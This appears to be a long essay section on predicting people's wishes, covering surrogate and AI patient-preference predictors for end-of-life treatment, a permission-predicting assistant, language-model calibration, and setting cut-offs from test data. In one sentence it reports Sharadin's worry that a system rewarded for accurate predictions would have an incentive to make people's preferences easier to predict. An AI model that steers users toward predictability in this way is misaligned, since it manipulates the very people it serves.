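If the assistant is 92% accurate, the base rate is 90% and self-agreement is 95%, the assistant has achieved (92 − 90) / (95 − 90), or 40% of the possible improvement. The baseline should be the best guess that uses no personal data, which for a yes-or-no question is the more common answer, because random guessing is too easy to beat. Like accuracy, the score weights both kinds of error equally, even if one is worse, so a buyer also needs the error rate among people who object.

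It also matters whether the 92% refers to yes-or-no answers or to positions on a scale. Suppose people rate their approval from 1 to 7, and the assistant acts for anyone it predicts will answer 5 or more. If its predictions are always one point too high, its accuracy on the scale is 83%, but it will wrongly act for everyone who answered 4. If everyone answered 4, all its decisions will be wrong. With the same accuracy on the scale, it could make no wrong decisions if nobody's answer was near the cut-off.

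Predicting what someone says in a survey is different from predicting what they choose when something is at stake. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they made decisions such as how much to share with another player. The interviews and survey answers that had helped so much in predicting attitudes didn't help predict these choices. The best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 of the scale on average, while simply predicting the average choice missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. A prediction that someone would approve of sharing their files deserves similar suspicion until the developer has checked such predictions against people's decisions about their own files.

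A model with mediocre average accuracy could still make a useful assistant. It might be right 73% of the time overall but 97% of the time on the cases where it is most confident, and if it can ask the person about everything else, it needs to be reliable only on those cases. Most of these studies report averages over every question, so we can't tell from those averages whether the models are reliable when they are most confident.

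## Predicting the treatment wishes of patients who cannot speak

Unlike an AI assistant that can ask the owner about a photo folder, doctors can't ask an unconscious patient which treatment they want, so a surrogate usually decides. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates also guess wrong, so a predictor that is wrong about 30% of patients could still improve on current practice.

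### How often surrogates are right

The usual benchmark is 68%, the share of patients' treatment choices that their surrogates predicted correctly in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). This review by David Shalowitz, David Wendler and colleagues covered 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients imagined being unable to decide, such as in a coma after a major stroke, and said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or CPR. Their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies compared 19,526 pairs of answers across 151 situations.

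Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy either. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after discussing the patient's wishes or hearing the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew*, however, cites research in which talking only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. If that is right, conversations can make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate, and a doctor who judges surrogates by how sure they sound will trust them too much.

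The 68% figure comes from studies that compare predictions with what healthy or at least competent people say about imagined situations, because nobody can find out what a patient wants while unconscious. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suspect that surrogates making real decisions do worse, because they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. More than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, so the figure may not apply to smaller decisions. It is also an average of widely varying results. In the dementia studies, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

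The base rate matters as much here as it does for deleting photos. A study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about four decisions. The results for three of the decisions show that a surrogate can be right about most patients while recognising almost none of those with unusual wishes.

| Decision | Patients who said yes | Surrogates right | Right if everyone gets the commoner answer | Patients with the rarer answer whom surrogates recognised |
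|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 195 of 200 | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Have a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug | 19 of 200 | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Join a standard clinical trial instead of taking the drug | 43 of 200 | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

In all three cases, a rule that ignored the patient would have been more accurate than the people who knew the patient best. The study also reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two people would reach by chance, given how often each says yes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance at predicting what patients want. That is too strong as a general claim but close to true for these stroke decisions.

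Surrogates' 68% accuracy may also be closer to the highest possible accuracy than it seems. According to the same paper, about 30% of patients change their own preferences unpredictably. If 70% of patients would give the same answer twice, then by the formula for self-agreement, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach is between 70% and about 82%. This maximum was probably higher in the surrogate studies, because patients and surrogates answered at around the same time, whereas the 30% includes changes over months or years. But a real patient may lose the ability to decide long after last discussing the subject, and then the 70% to 82% range is the relevant one.

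### Two kinds of predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed replacing or supplementing the surrogate's guess with data on what similar people want. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. The doctor enters his condition and characteristics into a computer, which uses surveys of similar people to estimate how likely he is to want antibiotics.

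No such database existed, so they tested a much cruder version that used only the patient's medical situation. It predicted that everyone would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody would want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were easier than average because many involved familiar subjects such as comas and CPR.

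Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to link treatment preferences with characteristics such as age, sex and religion. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised version that would instead use a language model. The model would be fine-tuned, or trained further, on data produced by the patient or describing them, which could include emails, blog posts, medical records and purchases. It would then serve as a digital twin that answers for the patient.

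Neither tool has reached patients. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) say in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame the design, which they think copies the faults of advance directives by producing a few broad preferences that take no account of the ward, the time available or the people involved. Someone with a severe brain injury, for example, may need a series of decisions over days as the outlook becomes clearer, and a single prediction that they would not want a ventilator doesn't help much with the later ones.

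### Tests on resuscitation and treatment choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) is the largest test of a predictor trained on real answers. Starke and colleagues trained three models using a survey of 1,811 older people in Switzerland, who had said whether they would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital's records would probably contain, and a personalised model added richer information on the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The best model was 70.6% accurate on people whose answers were not in its training data.

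Judging by the somewhat different sample that Meier and colleagues took from the same survey, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 65% of the time, and the best model is only about 5 points better. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the model has achieved roughly a fifth of the possible improvement. The partners did worse than all three models, so some of them may have done no better than always predicting "yes". The models were also trained on immediate answers, which most people gave without knowing how rarely CPR works.

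Language models have predicted treatment choices with similar accuracy, but so far only for synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from real choices by people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions by choosing between two treatments that differed in survival prospects, side effects and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of the answers and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time when the 28 example questions were the same for every patient, and 69.9% when they were chosen at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% with five examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten.

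The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 received one, three or five of each patient's choices and predicted another.

| Earlier choices GPT-4 saw | Accuracy | Average confidence it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79% |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79% |

The average confidence matches the average accuracy closely, but a model that reported 79% for every patient would match too.

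All these results are hard to apply to real patients because the data is synthetic. A statistical model generated the kidney patients' choices, so each patient weighed waiting time against years of kidney function by a fixed formula with some random variation. Real people misread questions, change their minds and care about things that aren't in the formula. The tests show that GPT-4, now an old model, could recover a simple pattern from a few examples, but not that any model can predict what a real patient would say about dialysis.

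A test on real patients and their surrogates would be more informative, but a small one could still mislead. Suppose researchers tested a model on 12 patient-surrogate pairs, and the model was right 80% of the time while the surrogates were right 55% of the time.

Twelve pairs are enough to suggest that one method is better if it wins consistently. If the model and the surrogates were equally good, the model would win at least 10 of the 12 pairs only about 2% of the time. But the averages don't show how many pairs it won, and a few very inaccurate surrogates could account for much of the gap. The surrogates' 55% is also 13 points below the usual benchmark. They may have known the patients unusually poorly, in which case the model's lead would be smaller against typical surrogates. The questions may also have been unusually hard, which would make the model's score more impressive than it looks.

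The sample can't establish the size of the lead either. If the model's accuracy varied from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval around 80% would run from about 67% to 93%, and the lower end is close to what surrogates usually achieve. Twelve pairs are even less informative about rare mistakes. Even if the model had made no disastrous errors with these 12 patients, that result would be consistent with a true rate of one such error in every five patients.

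### Which way the errors run

A predictor with 70.6% accuracy is wrong about 29 of every 100 patients, and a hospital needs to know what kind of mistakes these are. If the action is giving CPR, a false attribution means resuscitating someone who would have refused, and a missed endorsement means letting someone die who wanted an attempt. Suppose 65 of the 100 patients want CPR. One predictor's 29 mistakes could all be false attributions, while the mistakes of another equally accurate predictor could all be missed endorsements.

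| | Right | CPR given to people who would refuse it | CPR withheld from people who want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone CPR | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Predictor that seldom withholds | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| Predictor that often withholds | 71 | 9 | 20 |

If withholding wanted CPR is more than 2.2 times as bad as giving unwanted CPR, both predictors are worse than resuscitating everyone, even though both are more accurate. If giving unwanted CPR is three times as bad as withholding wanted CPR, the predictor that often withholds CPR is better than both the other predictor and resuscitating everyone. So a hospital can't decide whether to use a predictor, or which one, until it has judged how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

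Fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive CPR outside a hospital survive to be discharged, so it is less clear than it seems that withholding CPR from someone who wanted to live is far worse than giving unwanted treatment. Of the 20 people who would not receive CPR because of the last predictor, CPR would probably have saved at most one or two. The result would be different for a young patient or for a treatment that usually works.

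When the action is stopping treatment, the labels swap. A false attribution then means that a patient who wanted to go on living dies, an error that the majority in *Cruzan* thought nobody could correct. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Their crude rule predicts refusal for everyone in that situation, so it is wrong about everyone who would want treatment and about no one else.

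Surrogates err in both directions, but those in the stroke study more often missed a wish for something unusual than wrongly predicted one. They wrongly predicted "yes" to the clot-removal procedure for 9 patients and "no" for 17. For the clinical trial, the figures were 18 and 34.

People's own treatment preferences also seem to influence what they think a surrogate should choose. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and judged what the surrogate should choose. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. Support for treatment was 39.8% when the patient had normal cognition before the illness and 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for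 treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia.

The respondents weren't real surrogates, and they had no real patient's wishes to predict. But anyone who sets aside a written request because the patient has dementia isn't trying to predict what the patient would want. A predictor trained on patients' own answers would at least avoid that fault, though it could learn it if its training data also included records of surrogates' decisions.

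### When the evidence is about other people

Some philosophers would object to acting on the full database even if someone built it and it was very accurate. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the predictor with a puzzle from law. A blue bus kills a man, and nobody saw which company it belonged to. The Blue Bus Company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Civil courts normally require only a probability above 50%, yet many legal scholars think the company shouldn't lose the case on this evidence alone. Statistical evidence is called "naked" when it concerns the group and includes nothing about the particular event.

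Suppose the database shows that 90% of men like the patient with pneumonia (highly educated, Native American and over 50) would refuse antibiotics if they had advanced Alzheimer's. The doctors withhold them, and he dies. The prediction would have been the same if he had been one of the 10% who want antibiotics, but a daughter who had talked to him about it would probably have answered differently. Doctors using this method would also withhold antibiotics from every later patient like him, so no man in the minority would ever get the antibiotics he wants, just as the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident and its small rival for none.

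Sharadin concludes that people should worry about naked statistics in treatment decisions if they think such statistics are a serious problem in court, but can dismiss both worries if they think the legal one is confused. In a later paper, *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin makes a similar comparison with criminal sentencing. A judge should consider what makes this offender likely to reoffend and ignore the reoffending rate of people of the same race. A decision about resuscitation should likewise depend on what disposes this patient to want it.

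Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defend the predictor, arguing that it doesn't depend on a characteristic causing a preference. People born in the American Midwest, for example, may be less likely to want aggressive treatment at the end of life, and a predictor can use that pattern even if being born there didn't cause anyone's preference. They add that the predictor would include individual evidence wherever there was any, and that a family who saw its prediction could still say that this patient was different. They think the objection applies at most to a policy of following the prediction even when the family disagrees.

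They reply to the bus case that courts presume the defendant isn't liable, so the evidence has to be good enough to overturn that presumption. Many treatment decisions have no presumption for the statistics to overcome. If a patient with moderate Alzheimer's needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, for example, doctors no longer assume that they should prolong life.

This reply applies to the ventilator but not to CPR. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler accept that CPR is still the default unless there is clear reason to think the patient opposed it. Starke and colleagues tested their predictor on CPR, so the reply doesn't cover the decision for which the evidence on prediction is best.

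A better reply to Sharadin is that testimony from someone who knows the patient can be nearly as insensitive to the patient's real wishes as a bus company's market share. In the stroke results, surrogates said "yes" to the clot-dissolving drug for 98% of the patients who wanted it and for 4 of the 5 who didn't. They said "yes" to the clinical trial for 21% of those who wanted to join and 11% of those who didn't. The daughter's testimony seems superior because it would have been different if her father had wanted something else, but these results show that we can't assume this. The objection still holds when a surrogate can report something specific, such as a conversation after a friend's death, and that report should outweigh the database.

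Patients' own views of the method matter too. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler cite a survey in which 54% of patients would want their family to receive the prediction, 18% would want doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% would want doctors to follow it even if the family objected. Another 15% didn't want it used at all. Using group statistics hardly disrespects the autonomy of a patient who has agreed to it. But a hospital that let the predictor overrule families would be using it in a way that only 7% of these patients endorsed, however well it predicted their treatment choices.

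Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictors would be useful even if Sharadin is entirely right. When doctors know nothing about a patient's values, as often happens in intensive care, they already decide by the patient's best interests. That standard is traditionally based on what a reasonable person would want, so data on what people in general want is relevant to it in a way that it may not be to substituted judgment.

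### Personal data and Marchegiani's dilemma

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor partly to avoid this objection, because it would learn from the patient's own words. It is meant to predict what the patient would have chosen and to base the prediction on values the patient expressed. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the predictor avoids the objection only if the patient's emails, posts and records contain something that bears on the decision, and that in that case nobody needs it.

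If the patient's data contains something relevant, the family and doctors should read it for themselves. Training a model on a message strips away who the patient was talking to, when, and whether it was a joke. Such context can matter a great deal, as it did for a man in San Francisco whose "D.N.R." tattoo was the penalty for a lost poker bet. If the data contains nothing relevant, the model will still produce a prediction in the patient's style, using patterns from its general training. Marchegiani imagines a model that predicts a refusal of life support because the patient ordered Chinese food and watched horror films. Even if that prediction happened to be right, it would be based on general patterns, like the group predictor's, while appearing to be in the patient's own voice.

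The second half of the dilemma fits the evidence on digital twins, which predicted little better with 500 answers about a person than with a few demographic facts. Presenting a group prediction in the patient's own voice is also a real danger, because a relative who reads a refusal in his turns of phrase may not think to ask whether he was like the group. The relative would know to ask that if the prediction read "90% of people like your father would refuse."

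The first half is less convincing, because evidence can be personal and relevant even if it isn't a stated preference. In the kidney-allocation experiment, no single choice showed how a person weighed age against drinking habits, but a simple model fitted to 20 choices predicted the rest well. A family reading the same 20 choices might have missed the pattern. A patient's medical history could similarly contain a dozen small decisions that together show how much discomfort the patient would accept for a longer life.

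Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant statements in the patient's data, sort them into those for and against a treatment, and quote them with their date, source and context. The family and doctors would then decide. This seems the better starting point, because a mistaken search result is much easier to spot than a mistaken prediction. People would still have to interpret the statements, though, and *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports the SIAARTI Ethics Committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish.

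### Predictions that nobody can confirm

Earp and colleagues answer their critics mainly by comparing language models with people. Sharadin objects that models can change their answers when a question is reworded, but people do that too. Critics also say that nobody can validate the predictions, and Earp and colleagues agree. The patient may have left no record, can't answer now, and may die without recovering. Even patients who recover may have changed so much that they no longer give the answer they would have given before. But a surrogate's guess is just as hard to validate, for the same reasons. Earp and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare every method on the same imagined situations, and where possible study people shortly before they lose the ability to decide and again after they recover.

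An objection that applies equally to surrogates is no reason to prefer them, but the fact that surrogates share a flaw doesn't make the predictor trustworthy. Some of the evidence for its accuracy is also weaker than Earp and colleagues suggest. They cite Park and colleagues' interview-based twins as about 85% accurate, close to people's own consistency over two weeks. But the 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by that consistency, so the twins matched fewer than 85% of people's answers. Marchegiani also treats the figure as plain accuracy, so both sides of the argument have been using a number that is too high.

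Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that would avoid most of these problems. A model could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, and the person could then correct its predictions and approve the directive. The tool's developers at the National University of Singapore now describe it as a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities through structured scenarios, which is a step in this direction.

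Many patients might approve a draft directive that is wrong, since people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted about half of the political answers that researchers had secretly reversed. Sharadin also worries that rewarding a system for accurate predictions gives it an incentive to make people's preferences easier to predict. It would be safer for patients to answer the important questions first and for the model to then point out where their answers seem to conflict with each other or with its predictions.

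### Whether beating surrogates is enough

The argument for letting the more accurate method decide resembles the Fewer Mistakes Argument for presumed consent. Both assume that all mistakes are equally bad. A predictor could be right more often than surrogates and still cause more of the deaths that patients would most have wanted to avoid. Before its predictions could decide treatment, it would have to cause less total loss than surrogates do, counting both treatment given against a patient's wishes and wanted treatment withheld, with the loss from each error set in advance. It would have to do so both on average and for the groups of patients whose wishes it predicts worst.

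A predictor that is right 70% of the time isn't accurate enough to act on just because surrogates are right 68% of the time. Hospitals tolerate surrogates' errors because somebody has to decide, and because relatives have a standing that doesn't depend on their accuracy. A predictor that takes over the decision doesn't have that standing, so its error rate has to be acceptable in itself. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

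A predictor that advises surrogates should be judged by whether they choose better with its prediction than without it. Comparing the accuracy of the two working separately can't show this, so being more accurate than surrogates is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree about 57% of patients, and when they agree they will be right 83% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 52% of the time, so there is almost no reason to overrule the surrogate. Even if the predictor were right only 65% of the time, its agreement would still be a reason for more confidence in the surrogate's choice.

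In practice, surrogates and predictions will make some of the same mistakes, because both tend to miss patients with unusual wishes, so when they agree they will be right less than 83% of the time. Offering a prediction as advice can also do harm if a surrogate who remembers a real conversation defers to it. It is sensible to ask surrogates what they know and how they know it before showing them a prediction. If the surrogate and the prediction disagree, doctors can often use a short trial of treatment to gain time. A writer for the BMJ also supports offering advice because it could ease the burden on surrogates, even if respecting autonomy takes more than choosing the right treatment.

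Some patients have no surrogate, and Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler think predictors would be most useful and least objectionable for them. The alternative is usually a doctor's guess, and Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did. A hospital could reasonably act on a well-tested prediction for these patients, but the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. If wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, doctors need to be at least 80% sure that the patient would refuse before they withhold it. A 70% prediction of refusal isn't enough, even from a tool that is more accurate than most families.

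## Setting a cut-off from test data

A threshold is a probability, but an assistant acts on a score, which is the number its model produces. The cut-off is the score above which the assistant acts without asking. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the cut-off can equal the threshold. Few models are, so developers have to use test data to find the score that corresponds to the threshold they want. The permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built is a good example because they published detailed error rates and it predicts something an assistant might act on.

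### How the permission predictor works

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 US adults and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 permission questions, each describing a task and the personal data the assistant would share with other software to complete it. For each item of data, they could choose "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share".

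The predictor combines two methods. Collaborative filtering, which is common in recommendation systems, puts everyone's answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each request. It then fills in a user's missing answers using the answers of users with similar records. The other method prompts a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with a description of the user and a list of their past decisions, and the model returns a prediction and a confidence score.

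To combine the methods, Wu and colleagues add collaborative filtering's predictions to the language model's prompt as extra examples. They include only the most confident 35%, because including all of them worsened the results. The language model tends to follow these examples even when they are wrong.

The test used 7,563 decisions from 181 of the participants, and 2,319 of those decisions were refusals.

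| | Collaborative filtering | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Precision | 91.9% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Refusals wrongly predicted as permission | 16.7% | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| Permissions wrongly predicted as refusal | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

### Turning the percentages into counts

If the combined predictor had handled every request, it would have shared data about 4,820 times. About 350 of those would have been false attributions, or roughly two per participant. It would also have missed about 780 endorsements.

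Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a false attribution is than a missed endorsement. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.90, and a precision of 92.8% looks good enough. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99, so at most 48 of the 4,820 decisions to share could be unwelcome, and the predictor made about seven times as many. The predictor does less total harm than never sharing only if a false attribution is less than about 13 times as bad as a missed endorsement.

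The predictor is more accurate when it can leave difficult cases to the user. With a cut-off of 0.91 on its stated confidence, it was 94.4% accurate, but its coverage was only 25.9%. It would have decided about 1,960 requests, got about 110 of them wrong, and left the other 5,600 to the users.

The 94.4% accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so the 110 mistakes could be mostly data shared against people's wishes or mostly data withheld needlessly. The confident cases may also be the easy ones. The predictor was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, which most people were happy to share, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. If nearly everyone said yes in the confident quarter, a rule of always sharing might have done as well there.

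Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its most confident cases, with 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage. It can't make predictions about kinds of data it has never seen, but this simpler method may be the better choice for routine requests.

### When fewer requests are welcome

Precision depends on the base rate, as the photo folders showed. People in this test allowed 69% of requests, and the table shows what the same error rates would produce in 1,000 requests at other base rates.

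| Requests that are welcome | Welcome data shared | Unwelcome data shared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 809 | 8 | 99% |
| 69% | 590 | 47 | 93% |
| 30% | 256 | 106 | 71% |
| 10% | 85 | 137 | 38% |

At 30%, more than a quarter of what the assistant shares is data that people wanted to keep private.

Base rates varied a lot even within the study. When people gave a permanent answer about data that the task needed, they said yes about 95% of the time for entertainment but about 57% for finance. Error rates varied too, with the predictor wrongly approving 23.3% of unwelcome requests about people's social lives, compared with 15.2% of unwelcome requests overall.

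The 30% row may be closer to real use than the 69% row, because Wu and colleagues counted only the permanent answers, "always share" and "never share". For data that the task needed, 33.8% of answers were "always share" and 10.7% were "never share". The rest, more than half, were one of two forms of "ask me next time". The test also excluded participants who gave permanent answers in fewer than five scenarios.

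This probably makes the test easier than real use, since people are likely to ask for another chance to decide when their answer depends on the circumstances. It also changes what counts as an error. Someone who answers "share, but ask me next time" has endorsed sharing, but not sharing without asking first. If only "always share" counts as endorsement of acting without asking, the base rate is about 34%, and the same error rates would give a precision of about 74%. The true precision would probably be lower, because the predictor was never trained to recognise people who want to be asked.

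### The average case and the least certain one

A predictor with a precision of 92.8% can still fall short of a threshold of 0.90, because precision is an average over all the assistant's actions, while the threshold applies to each decision, including the least certain one.

Suppose that in 4,000 of the 4,820 decisions to share, the user had a 97% chance of agreeing, and in the other 820 the chance was 72%. The first group would contain about 120 false attributions and the second about 230, which gives the same total of 350 and the same average precision. With a threshold of 0.90, the assistant should not have decided on its own in any of the 820 cases, but the average doesn't show this.

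The published results show a similar gap. The predictor was correct on 94.4% of the quarter of requests where it was most confident and on 85.1% of all requests, so it must have been correct on only 82% of the remaining three-quarters. A developer who extended the assistant from the first quarter to all requests might be reassured by the overall accuracy of 85%, but the added decisions together would be only 82% accurate.

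Economists and statisticians who study discrimination call this problem infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a lender who approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The lender holds two groups to this standard, but 71% of borrowers repay in one and 64% in the other, because the first group has more borrowers well above the cut-off. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing average success rates can mislead in practice as well as in theory.

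To check a cut-off, a developer should look at the cases just above it. If the assistant acts on scores above 0.90, these might be the cases scoring between 0.90 and 0.93. If only 80% of the people in those cases endorse the action, the cut-off is too low, even if overall precision is high.

### How well calibrated language models are

The basic way to check calibration is to sort the test cases into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of people who endorsed the action. Researchers often summarise the result as the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each band. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The expected calibration error can be low even when the gap is large in the one band where the assistant acts, so developers should check that band separately.

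Language models are usually overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed the age at which someone would die. They reported 34.2% confidence that the guess was within one year of the correct age, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confidence that it was within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

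The models also rounded their confidence scores. On that task, 91.4% of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a model's scores are all 90%, 95% or 100%, cut-offs of 91% and 95% have the same effect, and a cut-off of 99% passes only the cases scored 100%. The reasoning models were also much better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

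Newer models are not reliably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, scored worst at 0.367. The score also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

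A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then try to settle them. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 61.7%, but it solved 10.3%.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
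|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The stated chances were far too high, but problems with higher scores were mostly more likely to be solved. Someone with time for only a few problems could sensibly start with the highest-scoring ones. Similarly, the developer of an assistant can often keep the model's score and choose the cut-off from observed error rates, without treating the score as a probability.

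Part of this overconfidence may arise because the model chose problems where its estimate was high, which favours problems where the estimate was too high. An assistant that acts only on its most confident predictions selects cases in a similar way, so a developer should expect its raw confidence to be least reliable in the cases where it acts.

### Repairing the scores

All these tests used questions about facts or problems. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) studied predictions of something closer to endorsement. Two small versions of Ministral 3 predicted whether a particular reader of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, would like or dislike a comment, based on between 3 and 71 of the reader's earlier reactions. The researchers measured confidence from the probability that the model assigned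 to each answer.

Without further training, the larger model was right 53.6% of the time. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence barely separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. A rule that used only the reader's past share of likes was right 59.0% of the time. Schwager and colleagues then trained the model on 57,185 reactions from other readers. Its accuracy rose to 75.8%, and its calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.006.

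Retraining therefore works well when a developer has thousands of real answers. With a few hundred, a simpler method is to replace each score with the observed endorsement rate for scores in its band. If 84% of people endorsed the action when the model's score was 95%, the assistant should treat a score of 95% as 84%. A simple change to the prompt can also improve the scores without any data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own than when it appears in the user's message, and recommends presenting the answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct.

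Repairing calibration doesn't make a model better at telling people apart. After training, the Ministral model still averaged only 78% confidence when it was right. Many of its correct predictions would fall below a 0.90 threshold, so an assistant using it would have to ask about them. Asking is right when the model has limited information, though a developer may find the result disappointing.

### Choosing a cut-off and confirming it

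Once the scores are calibrated, the developer can calculate, for each possible cut-off, the share of requests on which the assistant would act and the share of those actions that people would reject. Plotting one against the other shows how many more questions the assistant would have to ask to reduce errors by a given amount. The right cut-off is usually the lowest score at which cases just above it still meet the threshold.

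The developer then has to test that cut-off on new cases, because it may have looked best by luck. Suppose a team tries ten versions of an assistant on 100 actions each, and every version really has a 3% error rate. There is a 39% chance that at least one version makes no errors, and the team will probably want to release that one. Testing it on a second sample would usually turn up errors.

The two samples should contain different people. Schwager and colleagues kept 783 readers separate from the 3,247 whose reactions they used for training. Wu and colleagues divided the questions instead, so the predictor had seen other answers from every person it was tested on. Their results are a fair guide to how it would perform for established users, but not for new ones.

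The second sample also has to be large enough. If an assistant makes no errors in *n* actions, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 actions if there are no errors, and more if there are any.

| Error rate to rule out | With no errors | With 1 error | With 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
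| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

These figures are for actions, not requests. An assistant that acts on a quarter of requests needs about 1,200 requests to produce 300 actions. Checking 300 actions just above the cut-off takes far more data. If one action in 20 falls in that band, the developer needs about 6,000 actions in total.

An assistant also has to be much better than the target to pass. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 actions without an error. People's own inconsistency makes passing harder, because if 1% of the recorded answers are slips, even a perfect predictor has only a 5% chance of matching 300 in a row. A developer who says that an assistant is 99.9% reliable should be able to point to several thousand checked actions.

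### Conformal risk control

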